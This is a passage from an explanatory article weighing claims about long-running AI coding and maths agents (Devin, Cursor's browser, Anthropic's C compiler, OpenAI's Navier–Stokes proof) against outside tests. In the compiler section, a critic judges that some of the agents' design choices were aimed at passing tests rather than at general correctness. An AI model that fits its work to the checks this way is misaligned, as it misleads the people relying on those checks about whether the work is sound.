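| Agents | 1 | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 | About 10,000 |
| Running time | Not given | About a week | Two weeks | 88 hours |
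| Cost | Not given | Not given | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars |
| What outsiders could examine at first | Videos and a benchmark score | Source code | Source code | The proof, in prose and in Lean |

#### Devin

Devin is a coding agent from the company Cognition. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) gave two kinds of evidence for its abilities. One was a set of videos, including one of Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a freelancing website. The other was a score on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software repairs, where Devin fixed 13.86% of a random quarter of the tasks, up from a previous best of 1.96%. This was a large improvement, but Devin still failed about six times in seven, and viewers could not have worked out that failure rate from the videos.

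Carl Brown, a software engineer, went through the Upwork video step by step. Futurism quotes his complaint that the video "makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work". Brown said the customer had asked for instructions for running an existing program, but Devin wrote code instead. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had created itself. Brown did the requested job in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat ran into the next day.

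The company Answer.AI then gave Devin 20 tasks of its own. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive, and that the team found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would work. The first two tasks succeeded but only one of the other 18 did, so the team would have reported a perfect record if they had stopped after two.

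Three successes in 20 is 15%, very close to Cognition's benchmark score. The tasks were different and 20 is a small sample, so the match is partly luck. But the outside test contradicted the impression the videos gave, not the score Cognition had published.

#### Cursor's browser

In Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor said its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and written over a million lines of code. The announcement linked to the code and included a screenshot, but gave no test results or build instructions.

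Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile. Compiling it produced 34 errors, and none of the last 100 saved versions that embedding-shapes tried compiled cleanly. Cursor then added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) described following them on 19 January and getting a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign.

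Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview with Lin, helps explain both results. Cursor let its agents save code with small errors because making sure every version compiled would have slowed them all down. Lin said other agents soon fixed these errors, but with so many agents at work, there could nearly always be a new error somewhere. At their peak, the agents saved thousands of versions an hour. At that rate, 100 versions cover six minutes at most, so the search didn't go back far enough to show that the browser had never compiled. Cursor could have prevented the dispute by naming one version that worked.

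People did little during the run, since Lin could stop the agents but could not steer them. The description "from scratch" was less accurate, because the agents had brought in outside software for part of the page layout and for running JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. JavaScript was switched off at the time of the interview.

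The amount of code is a poor measure of achievement. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) calculated that writing this much code would take people about 110 years of work. But Willison's *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"* (2026) describes how embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, used a single agent to build, in three days, a browser that displays web pages. It had 20,000 lines, about a fiftieth as many as Lin reported. This shows that a browser can display pages with far less code, although a person directed that agent throughout and the smaller browser may handle fewer pages. Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, gave Cursor's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability and estimated that changes to it would take about four times as long as in a good codebase.

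Lin told Willison that Cursor never meant anyone to use the browser. The company wanted to see whether its harness could coordinate a very large number of agents, and the experiment is fairly good evidence that it could.

#### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the programming language C. He volunteers answers to several of the seven questions. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Carlini also lists what the new compiler couldn't do. For example, it still relied on GCC, a compiler that people have been improving since 1987, for one part of starting up Linux on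 some computers.

Nobody steered the agents from step to step, but Carlini put a lot of work into the tests and feedback they relied on. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug. This was possible only because a correct compiler already existed, and a company that wants a program unlike any other has nothing to compare it with.

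The agents had no internet access, but the task was not new to the model. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) writes that the model's training data clearly included code from GCC and LLVM, two well-known compiler projects. Lattner, who has spent much of his career on compilers, found nothing novel in the design and thought some choices were aimed more at passing the tests than at making a compiler that works in general. He still called the result "real progress" because the agents had kept the many parts of a large system consistent.

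Outsiders found faults that the announcement had not mentioned. Within hours, users reported that the compiler failed on "hello world", a very simple program, because it didn't look in the right folders for some standard files. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested it on Linux and on SQLite, the database program. It compiled all 2,844 C files in the chosen version of Linux without an error, but the last step, which joins the pieces into one program, failed with over 40,000 errors. Carlini had reported building a version of Linux that starts, so the outcome seems to depend on the set-up. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* reports that the compiler also accepted code with incompatible data types, which GCC rejects. Tests made up of correct programs would not reveal this fault.

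The compiler's build of SQLite gave correct results in every test but took over two hours for a job that GCC's unoptimised build did in ten seconds. It was 737 times slower overall, but a single query accounted for about 98% of the time. Without that query, it would have been roughly ten times slower. Simple operations took between one and seven times as long. The 737-fold slowdown is accurate but misleading as a measure of the compiler as a whole.

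#### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is fairly informative about what was attempted. OpenAI had an internal model work on all six open Millennium problems and a few additional problems. The model solved one of the six, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the additional problems the agents failed to solve.

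People also guided the work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a range of approaches. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, people gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, they also switched to a better version of the model. The shared ideas came from the agents, but people decided when to share them and where to use the computing power.

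The problem was open, so the model could not have seen a solution, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the general strategy over several years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they could make a fluid's speed grow without limit, but only with a force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet, found a way past this last obstacle.

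Whether the agents had other help is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. The dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It could change how much of the credit belongs to the agents, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

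The proof is easier to trust than the other three results because Lean checked it. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, and people then only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem. Outsiders can't repeat the run because the model is not public, but they can check the result without it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The September result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke.

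An executive at OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison prices at $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would come to $6.5 million at the same rate. More than half of the tokens went to the other problems. Someone budgeting for a similar effort should include the cost of those tokens, because OpenAI didn't know at the start which problem the agents would solve.

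The proof shows that agents can do very long and original work when a computer can check the result, but not that they can be left alone with work in which errors do serious harm. As in the Fermat project, failed attempts wasted only computing power and one success was enough, whereas an agent moving a payroll gets a single attempt.

### Whether activity becomes results

Lines of code, tokens and hours of running time measure only activity. Companies face the same problem when they try to measure what their staff gain from using agents.

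*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, but reversals reflect only the faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Developers told to double their output can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

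Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace. At the upper end, each release took about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have gone into larger or better releases. But people were probably also still reviewing, testing and deciding what to build at nearly their old speed, so finished code had to wait for them.

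An increase of 30% is still substantial, and the two studies don't contradict each other, since one counted proposed changes and the other counted products. A company should measure the result it wants, which for the payroll agent would be the number of employees whose first payslip is right, rather than the number of records it converted or emails it sent.

### Dismissing a real advance

People can also be too sceptical. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, argues that agents which seem to work alone for days have usually failed without anyone noticing, and gives Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler as examples of programs that "didn't work". Outside tests only partly support this. The browser displayed real pages, and the compiler produced a copy of SQLite that answered every query correctly. Gorman has better support for the claim that nobody has shown *reliable*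 unsupervised work of this length, and none of the four demonstrations is a counterexample. But it doesn't follow that no similar technology will ever do such work reliably.

A single failure or success is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will fail one in ten first tests, and people share a striking failure more readily than an ordinary success. The "hello world" bug was embarrassing, but a compiler that looks in the wrong folder can still translate thousands of complicated files correctly.

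Results also go out of date quickly. Anyone who concluded from Opus 4.5 that agents couldn't write a compiler for large programs would have been wrong less than three months later, when Opus 4.6 came out. Answer.AI tested Devin carefully for a month, but the version it tested dates from around the end of 2024, so the results don't show what Devin or any other agent can do now.

Sometimes the harness or the test is to blame for an agent's poor result. Using the same model, Cursor's agents did badly at rebuilding SQLite with one harness and succeeded with another. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback from people raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A test that allowed no feedback would have made GPT-4 look useless even for programmers willing to give feedback.

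The seven questions therefore apply to reports of failure too. Critics also choose which tasks to try and which results to publish, and some of the tasks may be impossible. One task that Answer.AI gave Devin was impossible because the hosting service didn't support what the team had asked for. The team marked the result as inconclusive but also criticised Devin, fairly, for spending more than a day on the task without noticing. Failure is much stronger evidence when current models with suitable tools repeatedly fail at work that people are known to do well, as they did when Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's tasks.
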